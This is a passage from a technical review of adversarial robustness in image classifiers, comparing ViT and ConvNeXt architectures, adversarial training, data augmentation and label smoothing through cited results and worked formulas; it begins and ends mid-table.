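|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.6 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
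| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.0 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

Ordinarily trained networks keep almost no accuracy under attacks of this strength, so adversarial training clearly worked for every architecture tested. With patch stems, ConvNeXt-T beat ViT-S by 4.6 points under attacks in the norm used for training. The isotropic ConvNeXt, which also uses convolution instead of attention, scored almost exactly the same as ViT-S, so the lack of attention doesn't seem to explain the gap. With convolutional stems, the gap between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T shrank to 1.4 points, so most of it came from the stem, the layers that first process the image. The remaining gap is about the sampling margin for 5,000 images, and ConvNeXt-T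 has about a quarter more weights.

The training recipe mattered more than any of these design choices. The patch-stem ConvNeXt-T reached 37.1% and ViT-S 31.8% under a basic recipe of 50 epochs from random weights with only random cropping. Each gained about 12 points, reaching the figures in the table, when training started from an ordinary trained network, used heavy augmentation and ran for longer. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from an earlier project scored 35.5% in the same test, only 1.6 points below ConvNeXt-T under the basic recipe.

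Other comparisons also give little support for ranking whole families, since convolutional networks appear both above and below ViTs. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own ImageNet benchmark, ViT-S/16 was 4.3 points more robust than a ResNet-50 of similar size, and VGG13, an old convolutional design, reached only 23.1%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a ViT-B/16 with 49.7% under AutoAttack and a ConvNeXt-L with 60.1%, but the ConvNeXt has more than twice as many weights. Singh and colleagues compared a ViT and a ConvNeXt that each had about 88 million weights, a convolutional stem and 250 epochs of training. The ViT reached 54.7% and the ConvNeXt 56.1%.

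MLP-Mixers are missing from this work. The evidence that adversarial training protects them comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested a single Mixer.

### Attacks in other norms

The linear example also shows why protection against one norm may not carry over to another. An ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, and the weak features add very little to that length. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the classifier has a margin of 0.38 with the weak features and 0 without them. An ℓ1 attacker with the same budget does best by perturbing only the strong feature, which leaves a margin of 0.5 with the weak features and 0 without them. Dropping the weak features, which was the right response to the ℓ∞ attacker, therefore reduces the margin against the other two.

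Real networks usually gain some robustness in norms they did not train on, but the amount varies widely. Singh and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S from an earlier project, each trained for 100 epochs against ℓ∞ attacks. The networks scored almost the same under ℓ∞ attacks, with 35.5% for ResNet-50 and 36.6% for ViT-S, so testing only that norm would have missed the difference between them. Under ℓ2 attacks, ResNet-50 scored 18.2% and ViT-S 41.4%. Under ℓ1 attacks, the scores were 3.9% and 21.8%.

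In the table above, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T with patch stems are within half a point of each other in both norms not used in training, which contradicts the idea that attention makes robustness transfer better. Changing the stem raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 accuracy by 10.4 points and its ℓ1 accuracy by 9.6, while its ℓ∞ accuracy rose by less than 1.

The convolutional stem also helps when training starts from random weights instead of an already trained network. In that setting, with the basic recipe, it raised ℓ2 accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% in ConvNeXt-T, from 20.8% to 40.0% in the isotropic version, and from 35.5% to 39.2% in ViT-S. ℓ1 accuracy also rose in all three.

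Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem has this effect, but one of their tests suggests that small filters matter. They gave ConvNeXt-T several two-layer stems that reduced the image by the same amount. ℓ2 accuracy was 47.8% when the first layer had 3 × 3 filters, but only 38.8% with 7 × 7 filters, barely above the patch stem's 38.1%. However, those stems started from random weights inside an otherwise trained network. When Singh and colleagues first trained the 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 versions properly without adversarial examples, the difference between them became negligible.

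Convolutional stems also help less in larger networks. In ConvNeXt-B, the stem added only 1.5 points of ℓ2 accuracy after 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues write that their medium-sized networks with convolutional stems beat the patch-stem versions against both attacks used in training and attacks that weren't, but in their results ViT-M's ℓ1 accuracy fell from 29.2% to 28.1% with the convolutional stem. ViT-B's fell too, from 33.1% to 31.2%. At this larger size, ViT does seem to transfer better than ConvNeXt. The two 88-million-weight networks were 1.5 points apart in ℓ∞, but the ViT scored 56.3% in ℓ2 and 32.1% in ℓ1, while the ConvNeXt scored 49.1% and 23.3%.

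Improving robustness in the norm used in training can reduce robustness in other norms. Starting from an ordinary trained network instead of random weights raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of ViT-S with a patch stem from 31.8% to 39.1%, but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 1 point and its ℓ1 accuracy by 2.5. With heavy augmentation, the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T gained 4.9 points in ℓ∞ but lost about 4 in both ℓ2 and ℓ1.

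Protection weakens steadily as attacks in the trained norm exceed the training budget. The large ConvNeXt, trained at 4/255, scored 56.1% at that budget, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Brief further training at 8/255 raised a version of this network to 33.2% at that budget.

### Corruptions and unusual photographs

Singh and colleagues tested robustness only to attacks, so the evidence on corruptions comes from Tang and colleagues, who used two forms of adversarial training. The standard form trains only on attacked images. They ran it with 20 attack steps at 8/255, and it reduced the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, as described earlier.

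Standard adversarial training made convolutional networks much more robust to attacks, but lowered their scores on ImageNet-C and under system noise. It slightly raised those scores for ViT and the Mixer. All these networks gave steadier predictions on the image sequences of ImageNet-P, though a network can be steady by giving the same wrong label in every frame.

In the other form, "half adversarial training", each batch contains equal numbers of clean images and their attacked versions. Tang and colleagues tried it on ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 with their plain recipe, and on ViT-B/16 with a stronger recipe designed for transformers, which includes Mixup and automatic augmentation. The worst-case columns give worst-case attack robustness (WCAR) at small, middle and large budgets (0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 for the ℓ∞ attacks).

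| Network and recipe | Training | Clean | Worst case: small | Middle | Large | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, plain | Ordinary | 66.7 | 22.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 3.9 | 18.5 |
| ViT-B/16, plain | Half, ε = 16/255 | 70.0 | 51.7 | 22.3 | 7.6 | 42.3 | 5.0 | 20.7 |
| Mixer-B/16, plain | Ordinary | 62.6 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 2.7 | 17.6 |
| Mixer-B/16, plain | Half, ε = 16/255 | 68.3 | 32.4 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 38.4 | 3.9 | 19.8 |
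| ViT-B/16, strong | Ordinary | 75.1 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 6.5 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16, strong | Half, ε = 0.5/255 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 6.6 | 19.5 |

Under the plain training recipe, adversarial training improved every measure for transformers and Mixers, including clean accuracy. Tang and colleagues concluded that it is "universally effective" for the robustness of these architectures. Convolutional networks lost clean accuracy, even when half of each training batch consisted of clean examples.

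Adversarial training helped on fewer measures with the strong recipe. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points instead of rising by 3.3. The score on ImageNet-O, the test with unfamiliar objects, fell by 1.4 points. ImageNet-A accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, well within its sampling margin of about 0.6. Robustness still improved against attacks, on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, and slightly against system noise. Each setting was run only once, so the fall on ImageNet-O may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit there or on ImageNet-A.

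The strong recipe alone improved ViT-B/16 on corruptions almost as much as adversarial training did. Without any adversarial training, the model scored 41.5 on ImageNet-C under the strong recipe, compared with 42.3 under the plain recipe with half adversarial training. The plain recipe's training images probably lacked variety, and the attacked images added some. Adversarial training added 12 points under the plain recipe but only 7 under the strong one, which already provided variety.

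The two ViT experiments also used different attack budgets in training, so we can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the budget. The budget was 32 times larger under the plain recipe. Under the strong recipe it was only 0.5/255, which probably explains why the last network in the table did so well against small attacks but had almost no protection against large ones. It may also explain why clean accuracy hardly changed. Tang and colleagues also tried training on attacked images alone under the strong recipe, but the network failed to converge. They suspect that attacks on top of heavy augmentation were too hard to fit.

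### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the robust model's clean accuracy but not what the same network would achieve with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. It compares each model's clean accuracy with the published accuracy of a normally trained network of the same architecture, or a closely related one if no exact match was found. The table shows the average difference in percentage points.

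| Images and attack | Robust models | Same or related architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The drop in accuracy from adversarial training depends on the task. It is about twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which has the same kind of small images but a tenth as many classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that almost any network can classify, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* found no visible drop, with all four models above 99.4%.

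The architecture-matched comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training as well as Bunzel claims, because the ordinary models' accuracies come from other people's training runs with other recipes. On ImageNet, the differences range from −20.5 points to +0.4, and a robust model that beats its ordinary counterpart probably does so because of a better recipe. The average loss of 8.5 points is still a reasonable guide to the accuracy an engineer gives up by choosing a robust ImageNet model from the leaderboard.

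Some of this loss in clean accuracy may be unnecessary for robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the normal budget. Weakening the perturbations on those images during training left robustness almost unchanged, and clean accuracy improved when the weaker perturbation was well chosen. Weakening them on the other images badly reduced robustness. All the networks in that study were convolutional, so it is unclear whether transformers behave the same way.

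*VanillaBench* doesn't break down the accuracy lost to adversarial training by architecture. The largest difference on record is still the one Tang and colleagues found, where ResNet-50 lost 18.5 points and ViT-B/16 lost 6.5. But after adversarial training the two networks were only 2.3 points apart. The other 9.7 points of the difference were there before adversarial training, because the plain recipe suited ResNet-50 and left ViT-B/16 at 66.6%. The strong recipe took ViT-B/16 to 75.1% without adversarial training, so most of the transformer's apparent advantage was due to a poor baseline.

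The perturbation budget used in training also matters. Tang and colleagues trained at 8/255, twice the usual budget for ImageNet. Singh and colleagues' comparisons include two ResNet-50s from another project, one trained at 4/255 with 65.9% clean accuracy and one trained at 8/255 with 54.9%. XCiT-S, a small transformer variant, fell from 72.3% to 63.5% for the same change. Doubling the budget lowered clean accuracy by 11 points for the convolutional network and about 9 for the transformer, a much smaller difference than the one between 18.5 and 6.5.

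Singh and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison at 4/255. After ordinary training, their three small networks with convolutional stems had clean accuracies between 79.2% and 80.9%. After 300 epochs of adversarial training, ConvNeXt-T had 72.7% and ViT-S had 72.6%. Each therefore lost between 6.5 and 8.3 points, and their losses differed by less than 2 points. The isotropic ConvNeXt, which has ViT's layout but no attention, lost at least 9 points.

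## Does data augmentation make models more robust?

Data augmentation takes much less compute than adversarial training, and it often raises clean accuracy instead of lowering it. It makes most networks more robust to corruptions, especially corruptions that resemble the augmentation, but it gives almost no protection against strong attacks. Combining it with adversarial training can raise robust accuracy by several percentage points or stop the network from learning at all.

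### How the augmentations work

Most training recipes already crop and flip images at random, but Mixup, AugMix and RandAugment change the images much more. Suppose a training image shows a dog, and one of its pixels has red, green and blue values of 200, 150 and 100.

Mixup picks a second photograph at random, say of a cat, and blends both the pixels and the labels with a random weight λ between 0 and 1:

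$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b$$

If the dog image has weight λ = 0.7, a dog pixel of (200, 150, 100) and a cat pixel of (100, 50, 200) in the same position blend to (170, 120, 130). The label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, so the loss is lowest when the network gives those two probabilities. Mixup draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α makes most blends look almost like one of the two originals, and a larger α makes nearly equal blends more common.

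AugMix keeps the label "dog". It makes several copies of the photograph, usually three, and distorts each with a short random chain of operations such as rotating or shifting. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the average with the original. If the pixel's red value is 180, 220 and 100 in the three copies and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 176. An equal blend with the original value of 200 gives 188. The full method also adds a loss term that penalises different predictions for different versions of the same photograph.

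RandAugment also keeps the label. It picks a fixed number of operations at random from a list and applies them one after another at the same strength. Singh and colleagues use two operations at strength 9. RandAugment might rotate the dog photograph and then solarise it, which inverts colour values above a threshold, so a red value of 200 becomes 55. Its predecessor, AutoAugment, uses combinations of operations that its developers found by searching for high clean accuracy.

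Two related techniques alter regions of the image. Cutout blanks out a square. CutMix pastes in a rectangle from another image and mixes the two images' labels in proportion to the area each occupies.

### Corruptions that resemble the augmentation

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to other corruptions. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. They fixed this selection method before looking at any augmentation's results. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates, averaged over five training runs. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image.

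| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Gain | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 58.1 | – | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 3.1 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 8.9 | 52.4 | 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage over the baseline on the ten new corruptions. Without two of them, its error is 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline. The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, because models that don't rely mainly on augmentation didn't do consistently worse on them. A small vision transformer did better, with an error of 41.1% compared with 44.5% on ImageNet-C.

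Benchmark users usually remove any augmentation that also appears in the test set, but Mintun and colleagues showed that the remaining augmentations can still resemble the test corruptions. AugMix contains no motion blur, for example, but it can overlay shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like blur. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, geometric operations applied in this way made a network much more robust to motion blur, while colour operations didn't help.

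To measure resemblance, they took an ordinary trained network and recorded how each distortion changes the output of its last hidden layer, averaged over many images. Writing f for that average change, a for a sampled augmentation and c for a corruption, the distance is

$$d = \min_{a}\,\bigl\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \bigr\|$$

Because the distance is a minimum, only the closest augmentation counts. This fits another of their results, in which a network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur stayed robust to impulse noise until almost none of its training images contained it. Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations, a smaller distance was associated with a lower error, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. A broad augmentation such as AugMix is therefore more likely to help with an unknown corruption, because some of its many outputs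 may resemble that corruption.

The size of the gain also depends on training details. Tang and colleagues started from almost the same ResNet-50 baseline on ImageNet-C, but AugMix improved it by only 2.9 points, far less than it improved their MLP-Mixer.

### The frequency account

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed another explanation for why an augmentation improves robustness to some corruptions and reduces it to others. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves vary from pixel to pixel and make up fine texture. The difference between a corrupted image and the original is also a sum of waves. Random noise contains far more high-frequency energy than natural photographs do, whereas fog and contrast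 changes are mostly low-frequency.

According to this account, training on noisy images teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which makes it more vulnerable to anything that disturbs those patterns. The ResNet-50 results on ImageNet fit this explanation well. The figures are accuracies, and the average covers 12 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Test images | Basic augmentation | Gaussian noise added | AutoAugment |
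|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 34.0 |
| Average of 12 | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

Yin and colleagues also added waves of one frequency at a time to the test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made it much more robust to high frequencies and slightly less robust to the lowest ones. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy under one type of noise from 68% to 83% but lowered accuracy under fog from 90% to 73%. This trade-off may be why adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-C scores of Tang and colleagues' convolutional networks.

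The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, expecting it to handle fog better, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their information there. Fog is also an exception for Mintun and colleagues, whose distance measure didn't predict how AutoAugment performed on it.

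*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A frequency profile measured on ResNet-50 may therefore be a poor guide to a transformer's.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as the dominant approach to corruption robustness. Its claim that augmentation "consistently improves robustness" is true of the averages above, but not of every corruption. Even AutoAugment, the best method overall in Yin and colleagues' comparison, made ResNet-50 worse on zoom blur.

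### Natural shifts and system noise

There is less evidence on these disturbances. Tang and colleagues report that augmentation improved robustness in most cases on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-P, with larger gains for transformers and Mixers than for convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and a set of images with altered textures. However, they attribute the transformer's advantage mainly to its architecture and describe the effects of other training choices as subtle.

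Under system noise, the two augmentations that Tang and colleagues tested had opposite effects. Mixup improved robustness and AugMix reduced it.

### Why augmentation does little against attacks

Augmentation trains a network on random distortions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. The linear classifier described earlier shows how large the difference is. It has a margin of 1.5, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2 lowers that by 1.2. Suppose the same change of 0.2 is instead added to or subtracted from each feature at random. Most of the changes then cancel out, and the typical effect on the margin is only

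$$0.2 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 100 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.22$$

With n equally weighted features, the attack is √n times as strong as random noise of the same size. A 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers, which makes the attack about 388 times as strong, so random distortions will almost never come close to the worst case.

Making a network less dependent on high frequencies doesn't solve this problem either. Yin and colleagues found that ordinary networks are fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies can search among the low ones. Attacks on ordinary networks use more high-frequency energy than natural images contain, and several unsuccessful defences tried to remove it by compressing the image.

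Heavy augmentation gave little protection in Bai and colleagues' tests. Their DeiT-S, trained with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness level), compared with 17.8% for a ResNet-50 trained without those augmentations. At the standard budget of 4/255, both scored 0.0%. Tang and colleagues found that augmentation lowered worst-case attack robustness in most cases, though such losses can only show up at small budgets.

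Augmentation can help more against attacks that change a small region of an image than against attacks that change the whole image. Bai and colleagues tested an attack that pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack was 19.7% with basic training, 31.5% with Mixup and 49.1% with CutMix. CutMix and RandAugment together reached 52.4%, above DeiT-S's 47.7%. CutMix also pastes foreign patches into photographs, so the resemblance between augmentation and attack probably matters here, as it does for corruptions. Adding Mixup to CutMix lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 39.8%, so adding more augmentation doesn't always help.

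### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, where accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) reports one CIFAR-10 run in which robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200. The paper also found that overfitting was worse with larger attack budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

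Wei and colleagues think the network discards useful features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a photograph of a car. Late in training, the network can reduce its loss further by ignoring wheels, which makes it less robust on new images. They found that networks rely less on shared features after the peak, but this evidence for their explanation is mostly correlational.

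Early attempts to improve robustness with more varied training images were disappointing. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that Cutout and Mixup did no better than stopping training when robustness peaked. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed that augmentation helps when combined with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's weights and updates it at every training step.

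The table shows the robust accuracy of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a mixture of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks and a third strong attack. The CutMix figure without averaging is calculated from the reported gain from combining two such networks.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Random crops | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.5 |

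CutMix lowered robust accuracy by about 1 point without weight averaging but raised it by 3 points with it. A study that tested CutMix only without averaging would have found that it doesn't help. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) concluded that Mixup and CutMix don't help when applied directly, because they push the network towards high frequencies while robust networks rely on low ones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the gain from CutMix under weight averaging.

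Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that averaging works like combining the votes of several networks, which helps if the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training. Three snapshots from one run had about the same accuracy, but on 10,000 images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. With random crops alone, the later snapshots were worse, so averaging them in helped less.

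Mixup gained 0.9 points over random crops, and CutMix gained 3.1. Mixup blends two photographs, which may destroy fine detail needed for robustness, whereas CutMix leaves the detail within each region intact.

They also tried CutMix, always with weight averaging, on six convolutional networks. Robust accuracy rose in all six, by 1.8 points in ResNet-18, 2.3 in ResNet-34 and between 2.9 and 3.6 in the four WideResNets. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.3 points in the two ResNets but rose by 1.2 to 2.0 points in the WideResNets. The larger networks probably had enough capacity to fit the harder images.

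### When strong augmentation stops training

Like Tang and colleagues with ViT-B/16, Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S failed to learn from attacked images under heavy augmentation. It reached only about 4% accuracy under a weak five-step PGD attack. They solved this by increasing the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, which raised accuracy to about 44%.

Heavy augmentation can make training collapse in convolutional networks too. ResNet-50 became very unstable with the same augmentations and sometimes collapsed. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) report that a ConvNeXt-T trained with heavy augmentation scored 0.08% on both clean and attacked images, close to the 0.1% or so that a network would score by giving the same answer for every image.

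An attacker can't fool a network that gives every input the same answer. Early in training, any feature the network starts to use gives the attacker something to exploit. If heavy augmentation also makes that feature hard to recognise, using it may not reduce the loss, and the network can get stuck giving the same answer.

Debenedetti and colleagues avoid this by changing the usual transformer recipe in three ways. They raise the attack budget gradually over the first ten epochs, limit augmentation to crops, flips and colour changes, and increase weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5. They added these changes one at a time to XCiT-S12, a transformer whose attention works across channels instead of patches. Most of the gain came from the lighter augmentation. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 28.7% to 29.4% with the gradual budget, then to 38.8% with light augmentation and to 41.8%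 with higher weight decay.

They then compared the two recipes on four architectures. PoolFormer has a transformer's layout but replaces attention with simple averaging over neighbouring patches.

| Network | Robust accuracy, heavy recipe | Robust accuracy, light recipe | Ordinary training, clean accuracy, heavy | Ordinary training, clean accuracy, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.7 | 41.8 | 80.5 | 79.0 |
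| DeiT-S | 32.7 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.1 (collapsed) | 44.4 | 79.9 | 77.7 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 75.7 |

In adversarial training, the light recipe gave higher robust accuracy in all four networks, but the gain ranged from 0.6 to 44 points, and the smallest gain is within sampling error. In ordinary training, the heavy recipe was better for all four. However, the recipes differ in more than augmentation. The adversarial runs with the light recipe also used the gradual budget and, except for PoolFormer, higher weight decay. Only the XCiT-S12 experiment isolates the effect of augmentation.

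For DeiT-S, the light recipe also beat Bai and colleagues' gradual augmentation, 37.9% to 35.5%. Bai and colleagues had found that removing strong augmentation made DeiT-S much less robust, but they switched from AdamW to SGD at the same time.

Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation raised the ℓ∞ robustness of their ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points. This seems to contradict the case for light augmentation, but they started from an ordinarily trained network, which already had useful features and so could avoid the difficult early phase. Their heavy-augmentation setting also included weight averaging, which Rebuffi and colleagues had found necessary for CutMix to help. Light augmentation is therefore the better starting point when training from random weights, while heavy augmentation is worth trying on a pretrained network with weight averaging.

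Augmentation probably helps when a network overfits the attacked images and harms it when it already has trouble fitting them. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small images, where overfitting is severe. Debenedetti and colleagues trained for about 100 epochs on ImageNet, which has 25 times as many images. But dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because Debenedetti and colleagues also found that light augmentation was best on a subset of ImageNet with only 100 classes. The network in that experiment had just 3 million weights, which may have made fitting difficult even with less data.

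*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a theoretical analysis. According to the paper, adding noise to training images provides more examples but weakens the signal in each, so it can harm generalisation unless there are enough images to compensate. The analysis covers injected noise, and it is unclear whether it also applies to Mixup or RandAugment.

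## Is the robustness gained from label smoothing real?

The robustness gained from label smoothing alone is mostly not real. Networks trained this way can score very well under PGD, but stronger attacks remove nearly all of the gain. Within adversarial training, smoothing every image's label equally changes robust accuracy very little, but smoothing labels more for hard images than for easy ones usually adds one to three points.

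### What smoothing does to the scores

With K classes and a smoothing strength s, label smoothing sets the target to 1 − s for the correct class and s/(K − 1) for each of the others. Papers often write s as ε, which is unrelated to the attack budget ε. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 90% for the correct class and about 1.1% for each wrong one.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets. Networks compute these probabilities from raw scores z, called logits, in such a way that the ratio of two classes' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores. At the optimum, therefore,

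$$e^{z_y - z_i} = \frac{1-s}{s/(K-1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad z_y - z_i = \log\frac{(1-s)(K-1)}{s}$$

For s = 0.1, the best gap between the correct class and any other is about 4.4 with 10 classes and 9.1 with 1,000. Hard labels, where the target is exactly 1, have no best gap. If m is the gap and is the same for every wrong class, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{hard}}(m) = \log\left(1 + (K-1)e^{-m}\right), \qquad L_{\text{smooth}}(m) = L_{\text{hard}}(m) + s\,m$$

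The hard loss keeps falling as the gap m between the scores grows, so training on it always pushes the scores further apart. Smoothing adds a penalty that grows with the gap. With ten classes and s = 0.1, widening the gap from 4.4 to 10 lowers the hard loss from 0.105 to 0.0004 but raises the smoothed loss from 0.54 to 1.00.

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) derived a similar penalty and measured the scores of trained networks. The scores ranged from about −5 to 15 with hard labels and from −0.08 to 0.7 at the strongest smoothing they tried. That setting gives the correct class a target of 19% and each of the other nine 9%, so s = 0.81 and the formula predicts a gap of 0.75, close to what they measured.

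A smaller gap alone doesn't make a network harder to attack. The linear classifier described earlier has a margin of 1.5, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 6, so an ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of 1.5/6 = 0.25 to change its answer. Halving every weight halves both numbers, so the attacker still needs 0.25. Smoothing can bring real robustness only if it also changes which features the network relies on.

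### The case for real robustness

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, argue that it does. They start from a linear approximation of the network, in which an ℓ∞ attacker can change the label from y to j if

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

The denominator is the gradient gap, which measures how fast the attacker can close the gap between the two scores. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that smoothing shrinks the gradient gap, so the attacker needs a larger budget. But they print a 1 in the numerator instead of the score gap, and smoothing shrinks the score gap too. The network becomes more robust only if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor than the score gap.

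Their other argument is that smoothing penalises overconfident answers, which they think pushes the decision boundary into regions with few images and leaves more room on either side. They tested this on synthetic data with two classes and features of varying reliability, using a variant of smoothing that gives all of s to the class with the lowest score. The resulting linear classifiers withstood attacks better than the classifier with the best possible clean accuracy, and had only slightly lower clean accuracy. This gain is real, because the worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula, which gradient masking can't affect.

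The results for deep networks are less convincing. One of these networks was a LeNet, a small early convolutional network, trained with s = 0.005 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Under BIM, a repeated version of FGSM, it kept 81.7% accuracy at a budget of 0.2 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), compared with 11.4% for an ordinary LeNet. At 0.4, which lets the attacker change every pixel by 40% of the range from black to white, it kept 81.5%. An adversarially trained LeNet fell from 94.0% to 49.8% over the same range. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a budget four times as large lowered the smoothed LeNet's accuracy only from 37.1% to 36.2%, while the adversarially trained one fell from 41.9% to 1.4%. Because much larger budgets hardly helped the attacker against the smoothed networks, the attack probably got stuck.

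Goibert and Dohmatob also used the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for a small perturbation that changes the label instead of working within a fixed budget. On MNIST, LeNets with standard smoothing scored between 2.2% and 5.8%, depending on s. The ordinary LeNet scored 2.6% and the adversarially trained one 44.2%. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 seemed to do better, rising from 1.5% without smoothing to 15.9% with s = 0.4. But they acknowledge in a footnote that they ran the attack for too few iterations in that test and that more "would have broken the models".

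### Stronger attacks on a smoothed network

Fu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing and no adversarial training. They used the smoothing strength described above, s = 0.81, because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of two adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, mostly under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The MultiTargeted attack aims at a different wrong class on each restart, and ODI picks starting points that make the network's outputs as varied as possible.

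| Attack | Label smoothing | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| FGSM, one step | 67.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0 | 52.3 | 56.1 |
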